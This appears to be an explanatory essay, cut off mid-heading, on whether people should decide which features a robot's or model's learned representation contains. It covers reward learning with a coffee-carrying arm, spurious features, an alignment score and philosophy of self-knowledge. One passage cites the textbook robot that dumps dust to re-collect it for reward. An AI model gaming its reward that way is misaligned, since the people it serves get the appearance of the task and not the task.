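# Are humans the right authority on which features of a task matter? Human feedback as ground truth for learned representations

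## What is a learned representation, and why ask who decides what belongs in it?

In machine learning, a representation is the simplified description of a situation on which a system bases its decisions. A camera produces millions of pixel values, and a robot acting on them needs a smaller description that keeps only what is relevant to its task. A learned representation is one that the system derives, wholly or partly, from data, whereas in older systems a programmer specified it. Much of that data comes from people, which raises the question of whether people should also be the final authority on what the representation contains.

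*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than a hundred papers, opens with a stock example in robotics, an arm that carries a mug of coffee. Suppose the arm's task is to bring the mug from a shelf to a table where someone is working at a laptop. The arm could take thousands of routes, and she likes some less than others because they pass over her keyboard. The objective, or reward function, is the rule that scores outcomes by how good they are for her. A feature is one aspect of the situation that a person or a machine can take into account, such as the tilt of the mug, its height above the table, its distance from the laptop, or the length of the route. The representation is the set of these features or, in a neural network, the internal numerical code that serves the same purpose.

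The person has a representation too, since she attends to a few things in the scene and ignores the pattern of the tablecloth. Researchers can therefore ask how closely hers matches the robot's. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) examine that question across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and report that a closer match to people does not always improve a machine's performance. So we can't assume the human representation is the best one, and anyone who wants machines to adopt it needs to explain why they should.

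### What a missing feature does

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write the person's objective as a weighted sum:

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

φ is the list of feature values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ is the list of weights, one per feature. The last term subtracts a penalty for the effort u she spends pushing the arm. A simple example with invented numbers ignores effort and uses two features, route length with a weight of −1 and closeness to the laptop with a weight of −2. A direct route over the keyboard has length 0.2 and closeness 1, so it scores −0.2 − 2 = −2.2. A detour has length 0.5 and closeness 0, so it scores −0.5, which is higher than the direct route's score and matches her preference.

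Without closeness on the list, the direct route scores −0.2, the detour still scores −0.5, and the robot carries the mug over the keyboard. It would choose the detour only if the weight on length were positive, but that would reward any long route, so the robot would wander even on an empty table. A more flexible formula does not help. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the choice of features limits which objectives a robot can learn, whether a weighted sum or a neural network combines them.

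### What people supply

The weights differ from person to person and, as Losey and colleagues note, even from day to day, so the robot has to get them from her. The information she gives it is called human feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, but most of what follows involves only a few kinds. In a demonstration, she guides the arm by hand along the whole route. In a correction, she lets it move by itself and pushes it when it goes wrong. She can also compare two routes and pick the better one, rate a single route with a number, or label a situation ("too close"). Comparisons dominate the training of language models, so much so that many researchers use "human feedback" to mean only comparisons.

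All of these give the robot only indirect information about features. She can also inform it directly, either by saying that distance from the laptop matters or by giving what Bobu and colleagues call a feature trace. To give one, she holds the mug above the laptop and draws it away, which gives the robot a series of positions ordered from closest to farthest. The researchers chose an ordering because people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on their preferences.

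A learner can use feedback in two ways. In imitation learning, it copies what the person did in each situation. In reward learning, it uses her behaviour to estimate her objective, then looks for actions that score well on that estimate. A reward model is a model trained to predict which outcomes people prefer. Imitation is simpler, but it copies her mistakes along with her skill and is of little use in situations she never demonstrated.

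### Listing the features, or letting a network find them

Someone still has to decide what goes into φ. In the older method, a designer lists the features by hand, and feedback only has to set the weights. This needs little data, and anyone can read the result. But such lists leave out relevant features, and Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible, even for expert designers, to name them all in advance for most real tasks.

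An incomplete list of features can lead a robot to learn the wrong preferences, because it attributes a person's feedback to whatever features it has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the robot's list included a mug's height above the table but not its tilt. When a person pushed the arm to keep the mug upright, the usual learning rule attributed each push to height, changed the weight on height, and produced a path that wavered up and down. In another test, the researchers asked twelve people to guide the arm so that the coffee stayed away from their own bodies. The robot's list included the laptop but not the body. Some of the routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person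 wanted the laptop avoided, even though that person had done exactly what the researchers asked.

A list of features can grow. In the method of *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), a language model receives a description of a robot arm carrying coffee near a laptop, a route that went wrong and the features already on the list, and has to propose another feature. Even a feature on the list can be wrong in its details. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that has learned to keep its distance but cannot tell which object on the table to keep away from. When someone moves the laptop, the person has to correct the arm before the robot can connect the feature with the laptop.

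The alternative is to feed camera images or joint positions straight into a neural network, together with the demonstrations, and let training extract the features, so that nobody has to list them. But demonstrations fit many explanations. If she steers the mug around the laptop once, the route also fits a wish to keep the mug upright or a fondness for curved paths, as Bobu and colleagues observe. When the data can't distinguish between these explanations, the network may learn the wrong one. Researchers call a feature spurious when it predicts the right answer in the training data but should not be relied on, though they disagree about why it should not. Relying on such a feature causes errors under distribution shift, when the situations in use differ from those in training.

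In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot controllers to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction told a real robot to place a cup on the left or the right target. In the training demonstrations, every purple cup went left with a blue towel in the background, and every green cup went right with the bare table behind it. The cup's color and the background therefore predicted the side as well as the instruction did. One model, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every trial that kept these pairings. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the opposite side, it failed every time by going for the side that the color and background had indicated in training.

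A closely related model, SmolVLA, learned from the same demonstrations and succeeded in 19 of 40 crossed trials (47.5%), while the other model succeeded in none. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one copy of each model and ran only forty crossed trials on each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to luck. Each demonstration was correct, with every cup on the side the instruction named. The problem came from a pattern the demonstrations shared, and the model's design affected how much that pattern mattered.

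More data of the same kind does not fix this. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) tested three controllers trained on a collection of over a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of coke, a task from a different part of the training data. In a test with a real arm, the researchers matched each camera position with one instruction during training, and the arm then succeeded in only 20% of the trials that paired them differently. Because the researchers knew that camera position had to vary, they could add demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, after which the arm succeeded in 75%.

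A designer who lists the features by hand decides what belongs in the representation. If a network learns the representation instead, that decision is shared among the people who gave the demonstrations, those who arranged the scenes and those who picked the model. Probably none of them thought of it as a decision, which is a good reason to ask who should make it.

### Feedback as ground truth

One answer is that the people who give the feedback should decide, and that the system should count as right when it agrees with them. In machine learning the answers treated as correct, against which a system is trained or scored, are the ground truth. Suppose the data consist of situations x₁ to xₙ, each with a person's answer yᵢ. Training looks for a model f that makes the average disagreement small:

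(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The function ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the person's. The state of the world enters this formula only through the person's answers. If she is wrong about a situation, training pulls the model towards her mistake, and testing the model on her other answers will not reveal the problem if she makes the same mistake in them.

The 2020 study by Bobu and colleagues contains a small example of this. They asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to the table, across a laptop, without risking a spill on it. Two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. Suppose someone labels all twelve routes acceptable and uses those labels as ground truth to score a model that judges routes. A model that correctly rejects the two risky routes would score ten out of twelve, or 83%, while one that approves every route would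 score 100%.

The researchers could tell that two routes were bad because they had set the goal themselves and fixed a minimum distance from the laptop. In a kitchen there is usually no such standard to check demonstrations against. Like many in the field, the researchers modelled people as noisy, which means more likely to choose a good route than a bad one but not certain to. From all twelve routes together, their method still inferred that the laptop was the thing to avoid, though with less confidence than from one good route. Allowing for noise works for occasional slips, but it offers much less protection when most of the routes come from people who share a false belief about what makes coffee spill.

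If she says that a full mug can tilt by forty degrees without spilling, she could be wrong about whether it spills. It is hard to say what she could be wrong about if she likes the mug to travel low over the table. Metz and colleagues describe the learned reward as an estimate of the true reward, but concede in a footnote that a true reward may not exist where people judge by taste and do so inconsistently.

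### Three questions in one

"Which features matter?" therefore combines questions that have different answers and need different evidence. The division below is this report's own, and none of the works cited here uses it in this form.

- The value question: what does the person want from the task?
- The causal question: what in the world affects whether she gets it?
- The diagnostic question: which features does this particular model in fact rely on?

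Losey and colleagues come close to separating value from cause. They give two reasons why someone might push a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee: it holds the mug at an angle that will spill the coffee, or it carries the mug higher above the table than she likes. Whether the angle will cause a spill is a matter of physics, but the right height depends on her preference.

A person can know what she wants but be wrong about what brings it about. Say she wants to keep her laptop dry, so she tells the robot to hold the mug level and move quickly. The mug stays level, but the coffee spills when the arm stops suddenly at the edge of the table, which she had not considered. The technician who installed the arm could make the opposite mistake, understanding the physics but not what she wants. He knows exactly how far a full mug can tilt, and he has programmed a wide detour around the laptop. But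 suppose the laptop is broken and about to be recycled, and she wants to protect the handwritten notes next to it, which the detour crosses.

Someone can answer the other two questions correctly and still get the diagnostic question wrong. She wants the laptop dry, she knows what makes coffee spill, and every morning for a week she has watched the arm swing wide of the laptop. She concludes that it avoids laptops. But the laptop has always stood on a blue mat, and the model relies on the mat. When she works without the mat one day, the arm carries the mug over the keyboard. Experts have this difficulty too. Bobu and colleagues note in their review that a robot's behaviour rarely reveals the underlying reason for a failure, and Xing and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work that they could not pinpoint which correlations the controllers trained on the large collection exploit.

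We can answer the value question by asking her or watching what she chooses. We can answer the causal question by experimenting with a full mug, and the diagnostic question with tests like the one that crossed cups and backgrounds. She seems to have a strong claim to authority on value, but she has no special standing on how hot liquids behave. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may have information she lacks, for instance because it can see a useful tool that she cannot.

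In practice, a single correction can mix these questions. When she pushes the arm away from the laptop, she may be expressing a wish about the laptop, a belief about when coffee spills, or a suspicion that the robot has not detected the laptop at all. The learning rule receives a force on the arm's joints, which Losey and colleagues treat as evidence about θ, the weights that represent what she wants. If she pushed because of a false belief about coffee, the robot records that belief as a preference.

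## Why might the people a system serves be the authority on which features matter?

When the woman with the laptop pushes the arm, the robot has to work out what she meant using only the features it has. An obvious remedy is to give it the features she uses. Bobu and colleagues defend that remedy in their 2024 review and want researchers to pursue it as a goal in its own right, alongside teaching the robot any particular task. Their case rests on claims about whose task it is, who judges the outcome and how people produce feedback, and these claims don't all support the same conclusion.

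### From her objective to her features

The objective belongs to the person the system serves. Bobu and colleagues write r* for the reward function that captures her preferences over states of the world. They assume that she implicitly knows this function and how to act on it, while the robot has to learn it from her. *What Matters to You?* (2023) makes the same assumption for robots that learn from camera images. The assumption is hard to dispute for matters of taste.

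Bobu and Peng argued in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022) that people are "best suited" to tell a robot which aspects of a task matter because they will be the "ultimate evaluator" of the system's success. Bobu's 2023 doctoral thesis, which has the same title, gave a slightly different reason. It argued that people are "uniquely equipped" to communicate what they care about because they have personal representations of their tasks. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) reduces the argument to a remark that robots will work in the service of people, so it is increasingly important that robots interpret the world as people do.

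The claim about feedback starts from the fact that neither she nor the robot has access to the complete state of the kitchen. She has only what she sees and hears, o_H, and the robot has only the data from its cameras and joint sensors, o_R. Drawing on neuroscience and cognitive psychology, Bobu and colleagues assume that she ignores much of o_H and condenses the rest into a task representation, φ_H(o_H). To decide whether two unfamiliar objects have the same shape, for example, she might look around both and build a rough three-dimensional model. When she pushes the robot's arm, she is responding to φ_H(o_H), but the robot interprets the push as a response to its own representation, φ_R(o_R). If the two representations differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward function, like the robot that had no feature for tilt and mistook her efforts to keep the mug upright for a preference about height.

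The researchers conclude from all this that the robot's representation should match hers, though the claim about feedback doesn't support quite that much. To interpret her pushes, the robot has to know which features she was responding to, but it can still keep other features of its own. The 2023 review *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, distinguishes studies that bridge two representations, by finding a common space for both, from studies that make the two more alike. A bridge would be enough for interpreting her pushes. The reason for limiting the robot to her features has to come from her role as judge.

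The older tradition behind the argument gave people authority over objectives and left the features to someone else. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) reversed the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a known reward by looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a game in which a person and a robot share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. She therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and it has a reason to learn from her. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) argues more generally that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence about it.

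None of this required the person to supply the features. For large problems, Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features fixed in advance, and the robot in the 2016 game is given the form of the reward function and lacks only its parameters. Bobu and Peng observe that much research on human-robot interaction has assumed that the robot has access to every aspect of the environment that a person might care about. The 2024 review, which Dragan also co-wrote, extends the person's authority from the weights to the list of features. This is a bigger step than it may look, because a low weight means that the person cares little about a feature, but she may leave one off the list only because she hasn't thought of it.

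### Four requirements and a score

Bobu and colleagues require, as one of four criteria, that a good representation capture every relevant aspect of the task, so that some reward function over its features can express what the person truly wants. They give the textbook example of a robot that earns reward for the dust it collects from the floor. Its best strategy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again, because its representation leaves out whether it has covered the whole house and whether it has added dust itself.

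The representation should also leave out irrelevant aspects, so that the robot does not rely on spurious features. Teaching the representation should take as little of the person's time and effort as possible. People should be able to understand it, for legal, ethical and safety reasons as well as for ease of use.

From these requirements the researchers build a score for how well a robot's representation matches a person's:

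ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = − min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R)

φ_H(o_H) is her list of numbers for a situation s, and φ_R(o_R) is the robot's list for the same situation. F is a matrix that translates the robot's numbers into estimates of hers. It can only scale the robot's numbers and add them together, so it can't add a constant. The expression between the double bars is the gap between her numbers and those estimates. Squaring it gives the error for one situation, Σ adds up the errors over all situations, and min means that we use the F that makes the total smallest. That smallest total is the recovery error, which measures how much of her representation such a translation cannot reconstruct from the robot's. dim(Φ_R) is how many numbers the robot's representation contains, and λ is a penalty per number, set by the designer. Both terms lower the score, so a score nearer to zero is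 better.

The recovery error accounts for completeness, and the penalty is meant to discourage irrelevant features. Translations are restricted to linear ones to save her time, because she might have to label a great many examples for a complicated one. The researchers add that if the translation is easy to learn, explanation takes little extra work, because the robot can show her situations together with its estimate of her features in each.

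A raw camera image may well contain everything she attends to, but it does badly on this score. Even a small image with ten thousand pixel values would lose 1,000 points at λ = 0.1, and a linear translation is unlikely to turn pixels into distance from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues admit they have no practical way to find the representation with the highest score. They offer the score as a standard for judging future methods.

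### The crack in the mug

To see how the score works, suppose she attends to two things, the tilt of the mug and its closeness to the laptop, and each is either 0 or 1. There are then four possible situations, written with tilt first: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Let λ be 0.1.

A robot that tracks only tilt has to estimate closeness from tilt. Its best estimate is half the tilt value, which gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5 where her values are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squared errors are 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 1.5. The penalty of 0.1 for tracking one feature brings the score to −1.6. If the robot also tracks closeness, the error disappears and only the penalty for two features remains.

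| What the robot tracks | Recovery error | Charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 1.5 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Tilt and closeness | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tilt, closeness and table color | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tilt, closeness and a crack in the mug | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The first three rows give the results we would want. Closeness adds far more to the score than its penalty takes away, while table color adds nothing and has a penalty of 0.1. In the last row, the robot's camera has detected a hairline crack near the base of the mug that the person has overlooked. Coffee seeps through the crack, so it clearly affects whether her laptop stays dry. But including the crack lowers the score by 0.1, just as including table color does, so the score doesn't distinguish an irrelevant feature from one the person missed.

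A smaller λ doesn't help. Bobu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 when they apply the score to data from earlier experiments, and that value would make the penalty for tracking the crack tiny. But as long as she is unaware of the crack, tracking it doesn't raise the score, however small the penalty.

Now suppose someone points out the crack to her, and the cracked mug was the one in the first and last of the four situations. Her representation then has three numbers per situation. The robot that tracks only tilt and closeness can no longer recover all three, so its score falls from −0.2 to about −1.53. The robot that also tracks the crack stays at −0.3 and is now much the better aligned of the two, although only her knowledge has changed.

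Bobu and colleagues' notation can represent this problem. They distinguish r*, the person's actual preferences over states of the world, from r_H, the reward function she works with, which approximates r* using only the features in φ_H. If she wants a dry laptop, then r* depends on the leak, which no formula in tilt and closeness can express. Their completeness requirement is that the representation can express r*, but the score measures whether φ_H can be recovered. The two tests agree only if φ_H includes everything r* depends on. Bobu and colleagues do allow that a robot may see or know something the person doesn't, but capturing it doesn't raise the score.

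For robots that serve several people, they suggest aligning with the union of everyone's features, with each person separately, or with some combination. A union would help if a colleague had noticed the crack, but it would also include table color if another colleague thought that mattered.

Counting features is a crude test of relevance. If the laptop sits on a blue mat in all four situations, a robot that tracks closeness to the mat scores the same −0.2 as one that tracks closeness to the laptop. In principle, this problem doesn't arise under the definition, because the score is summed over every possible situation, including those without a mat, but in practice a researcher has only a sample to compute it from.

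### Do human-like representations generalize better?

Bobu and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on whose task it is. They suggest that a robot that uses the same features people do may avoid relying on irrelevant ones and so cope better with new situations. If so, an engineer who cares only about performance has a reason to copy human representations.

The comparisons in their review bear on this question only indirectly. Tucker, Zhou and Shah compared raw observations with a network that had learned partly from human task data, and found that the network's representation was up to 60% better aligned with the human one. In the work on feature traces, features that a person taught one at a time had only a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but most of that advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. In the remaining comparison, a network with human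 supervision and enough data usually matched the human representation better than either raw observations or a network without supervision.

These studies measure closeness to the human representation, which is not the same as success in new situations. Bobu and Peng cite the feature traces as leading to rewards that generalize better for far less human effort, which is some support. But the measure has a problem too. When Bobu and colleagues recomputed two of the comparisons with their own score, they used a known list of one to four features as the human representation. That list is complete by definition, so a study with this design can't show what happens when people overlook something.

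Vision research offers a more direct test. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether models learn better from a few examples when they represent images as people do. They motivate the question with a sixteenth-century alchemist who watches a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. The alchemist would probably learn little, since he has the wrong assumptions about how the world works. The example depends on the chemist being the teacher. If the alchemist were the teacher, a chemist who adopted his concepts would understand him better but know less chemistry. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that alignment is a useful source of assumptions to the extent that people represent the world accurately.

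Their theory treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to the dog than to the fish?", and the student uses the answers to place the object in relation to things it already knows. Suppose the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions. Each answer then carries only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

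bits of usable information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. With no disagreement C is 1. With 10% disagreement it is about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 50% it is zero, and no number of answers will do. Beyond that point C rises again, because a student who knows that most of the answers are the wrong way round can simply reverse them. A graph of learning ability against agreement is therefore shaped like a U.

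To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 existing vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models that agreed most with people learned best from few examples. They also did best on three collections of difficult images, with the following average accuracies when the researchers measured agreement by ordinary correlation:

| Group of models | Photographs that fool most models | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Black-and-white sketches |
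|---|---|---|---|
| Five most human-like | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Five closest to average | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Five least human-like | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The least human-like models beat the average ones throughout, which looks like the U, though it is less clear that the theory explains it. The theorem puts the bottom of the U at 50% agreement, where the student's answers are unrelated to the teacher's. The experiment puts it at the average of the 491 models, because the statistical test scores each model by its squared distance from that average. These are the same point only if the average model agrees with people on about half of the questions, the level expected by chance.

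The groups of five also make the pattern look stronger than it is across the whole set of models. Agreement with people predicts about 20% of the variation in how well models learn from a single example. For the three difficult collections, the correlations range from 0.11 to 0.24 after the researchers control for each model's general accuracy. Models of the same family also tend to cluster, so five models may not be five independent pieces of evidence. All the models in the BEiT family agree very little with people but learn well from few examples.

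Comparing existing models also cannot show that being human-like is what helps. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training on a larger image collection raised both agreement with people and learning ability, and training a model to copy another model seems to have done the same. Either could produce a correlation between the two. The effect was also weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs on which the researchers had measured agreement. They conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary.

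An experiment that changes a model's representation can avoid some of these problems. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with a large model of images and text and existing human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. They adjusted the model's representation with a linear map, much like the F in the alignment score, and the model's agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%. The highest achievable agreement was about 67%, because people disagree with one another.

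The adjusted model then picked the odd one out in about ten million sets of three photographs, and the researchers trained other vision models to reproduce its choices while staying close to their original settings. Before this training, one of those models placed lizards near certain plants and fruits with a similar texture, color or background. Afterwards it placed them near other animals.

When the models had to learn categories from one labelled example each, performance improved for 32 of 40 combinations of model and image collection. All the models improved on tests with new images from different subgroups than the training images, such as unfamiliar kinds within a familiar category. Accuracy on photographs that most models misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are better evidence than a correlation because they compare the same model before and after.

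Even so, the models learned from human judgments and a stronger teacher model at the same time, so comparing them before and after training doesn't separate the two effects. In a test of similarity between broad categories, one model's answers matched people's 36% of the time before training. The figure rose to 56% after it was trained to copy the unadjusted teacher, and to 68% with a teacher adjusted to human judgments. The teacher alone can therefore change a model a good deal, and may also account for part of the gain in accuracy.

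Measuring generalization this way is also somewhat circular. In both studies a model gets a photograph right when it gives the label that people would give, so human-like categories start with an advantage. Sucholutsky and Griffiths openly assume that their tasks are ones people designed or can at least solve easily. For protein folding or drug design, they would align a model with physical or mathematical laws instead. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe human judgment as full of flaws and contradictions, and doubt that perfect alignment with it is always desirable.

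In these experiments, "human" means the average of a crowd. After training, the models of Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the same odd one out as the majority in 66% to 69% of the broad-category sets, while individual participants matched the rest of the group only 62% of the time. A model can therefore match the typical human judgment more often than individual people do, which is useful for telling animals from plants. But the woman with the laptop is one person with her own views about mugs, and nobody in either experiment was asked which features matter for a task. The results suggest that moving a vision model towards the human average often helps it recognize ordinary things, which people are good at. They give no reason to prefer her list of features to one that includes the crack.

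### From judging the result to knowing what produced it

Her authority over features therefore has to come from her role as judge, and this is the weakest part of the argument. She can see that her laptop is wet without knowing whether the mug tilted, leaked or stopped too suddenly. Even if her verdict on the result is the only one that counts, she might have no idea which features produced that result. Bobu and Peng go from "ultimate evaluator" to "best suited" in a single sentence, but they need a reason to think that a good judge of outcomes also understands their causes.

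Their wording makes it easy to miss the gap between what people value and what causes an outcome. They expect the features that people teach to be "causal" for the tasks a robot may face, and the 2024 review likewise hopes that an aligned representation will capture "causal task features". But their example of how people differ is about values: one person wants the coffee as quickly as possible and doesn't mind a mess, while another would rather the robot avoided spills. Each person can settle what they prefer by saying so, but not the causal question of how fast a full mug can travel before it spills.

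Whether the person is better suited to judge which features matter also depends on whom she is compared with. Bobu and Peng compare her with a designer who chooses the features before the robot meets its users. They have a good case, because no designer could know about the handwritten notes next to a broken laptop. It is much less clear that she is better suited than someone who has spent a week testing full mugs, at least where mugs are concerned.

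Bobu and Peng argue that people are best equipped to describe which aspects of their environments are useful to a robot, because they have adapted those environments to the tasks they want done. The argument has some force, because someone knows where they put their laptop and which of their cupboard doors swings open by itself, and data from other people's kitchens will contain neither fact. But arranging a kitchen mostly teaches them about the arrangement, and less about things they didn't arrange, such as a crack in a mug.

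Defining success as whatever satisfies her would make her the authority on the result, but not necessarily on which features lead to it. The features that matter would then be whatever affects her satisfaction, and she may not know all of them. The crack affects her satisfaction by wetting the laptop, even if she has never noticed it.

One of the failures Bobu lists at the start of the thesis is a flight control system that fought its pilot for control until the aircraft dived into the ocean. Bobu's diagnosis is that the system did not recognize that the pilot was unaware of a new design feature. If the system had simply adopted the pilot's representation, it would have lost that feature. By Bobu's diagnosis, it needed an estimate of what the pilot knew, held separately from its own information. The thesis proposes that the person and the robot search together for a shared representation,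 which assumes less about the person than the claim that she is best suited to say what matters.

Bobu and Peng also make a more cautious claim at the end, that asking people for their input appears critical because they will be the true evaluators. That follows, since nobody can serve a user well without finding out what she wants. She may also be right about the features most of the time, because anyone who has carried coffee for years knows a fair amount about spills. But that knowledge would come from carrying coffee, and a user who had never lifted a mug would be just as entitled to judge whether the laptop was dry.

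## Can a person be wrong about what matters to them?

Being entitled to judge a result is different from being a good source of information about what causes it. "Authority" can mean either of these, or something stronger than both.

Suppose the woman with the laptop tells the robot that the mug's height above the table doesn't matter. She might have constitutive authority, meaning that her judgment makes height irrelevant, just as naming a dog Rex makes Rex its name. She might have evidential authority, meaning that height is already irrelevant and her judgment is good evidence of that, as a thermometer reading is good evidence of the temperature. Or she might have a right to decide, so that the robot should ignore height even if she is wrong and will regret it. She can have any one of these without the others, and it is easy to argue for one and then rely on another.

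### Making it so, or finding it out

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, while Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this a dispute about the order of determination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, an article on his work, gives its general form:

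x is F ↔ S judges that x is F, under certain conditions

The arrow means "if and only if". With the woman as S and "matters to her" as F, the formula means that her judgments about what matters to her are correct and complete, at least under the right conditions. This could be true because her judgments determine what matters to her or because she is very good at detecting it. Even perfect agreement between what she says and what matters to her would not show which explanation is right.

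Wright allows judgment to settle the facts only if the formula passes four tests. We must be able to tell that it is true from the concepts alone. The conditions it sets for judging must have real content, so "whatever it takes to be right" won't do. They must not presuppose any facts about which things are F. And there must be no better explanation of why judgments and facts agree. Color passes because the conditions are ordinary ones such as daylight and normal eyesight. Shape fails, partly because the conditions must require that an object keep its shape while someone inspects it, which is a fact about shape. How far a mug can tilt before it spills surely belongs with shape.

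Wants are more like intentions, which Wright treats as a special case. A woman who judges that she intends to go shopping normally does intend to, provided she understands the idea, is paying attention and is not deceiving herself. But "not deceiving herself" could end up meaning just "not wrong for any reason", which would make the formula trivial. Wright therefore presumes that people aren't deceiving themselves unless there is evidence that they are. Her judgment then settles what she intends unless such evidence appears. Miller (2009) objects in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention* that the same defence would make shape depend on judgment too. If he is right, we need some other explanation of why her judgment has so much more authority about her wants than about spills.

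Baker makes a more limited claim in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*. When someone asks herself what she wants to do, she may be asking which of her wants is strongest, and neither the pull of each want nor the vividness of the feeling gives a definite answer. Baker argues that her own answer then partly determines what she most wants. The woman may have had no settled view about height until the robot asked, and saying that it doesn't matter may have helped to make that true. (Psychologists, too, have evidence that people construct preferences when someone asks for them.)

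But she may also have a settled want that she hasn't noticed. In *Self-knowledge*, Wright (1998) says that anyone who understands "I have a headache" and says it sincerely is right, whereas sincere claims about beliefs, hopes and wants can be false because of wishful thinking or self-deception. Even so, Wright thinks we can't regard anyone as generally unreliable about her own attitudes. If she has poor color vision, we can stop trusting her about colors, but if we dismissed everything she told us about her hopes and fears, we would hardly be treating her as someone with a mind.

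Wright's example of a want discovered late comes from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma learns that her friend Harriet loves Mr Knightley, is surprised by how much this upsets her, and concludes after a few minutes that he must marry nobody but herself. She infers what she wants from her own reaction, and a real person who did the same could be badly mistaken.

When people list the features that matter to them, they are often drawing a conclusion, as Emma did, rather than reporting something they feel directly, like a headache. The woman may tell the robot that only the laptop matters and then notice that she flinches whenever the mug passes over her notes. A friend who saw her flinch could have realized before she did that the notes mattered to her too. The robot could also have inferred this if its representation included the notes.

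### If her actual wants settle it

The simplest account is that what matters to a person is whatever she actually wants. Murphy (1999) defends a view of this kind in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, against what he describes as a consensus among philosophers who explain well-being in terms of desire.

On this account, she can still be wrong about anything she wants only as a means. If she wants speed only because she believes it prevents spills, she is making a causal claim, which may be false. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Her word would be decisive only for criteria of that kind.

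Wants also have conditions that nobody states. In Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting What You Want* (2019), Millie wants to drink milk. If she drinks spoiled milk, she has drunk milk but hasn't got what she wanted. Likewise, our user may say that all she cares about is having coffee on the table, and then object when it arrives cold. Temperature already mattered to her when she said this, so her statement was false by her own standards.

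On the simple account, she cannot be wrong to want something for its own sake. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers this a serious weakness. He discusses six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He raises three problems for revealed preferences, the ones that show in behaviour. People want things that harm them, for instance because of addiction. They have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious. They also scale down their wants to fit their circumstances.

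There is a further difficulty in finding out what someone's actual wants are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that most researchers use to infer wants from choices:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that she makes choice c, U is how much she wants the result, and E is the average over the possible results. β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always takes the better option.

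In the first section, the detour scored −0.5 and the direct route over the keyboard scored −2.2. At β = 1, the woman chooses the detour about 85% of the time. A second woman with exactly opposite wants would score the detour at 0.5 and the direct route at 2.2. If she tends to choose whatever she wants least, so that β is −1, she also chooses the detour about 85% of the time.

The second woman is absurd, but the choices don't rule her out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) result that even a preference for simpler explanations would not rule out people who act against their own wants. So a robot can't tell from her choices alone whether she has made a mistake. Someone has to give it an assumption about how people go wrong.

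### What she would want if she knew more

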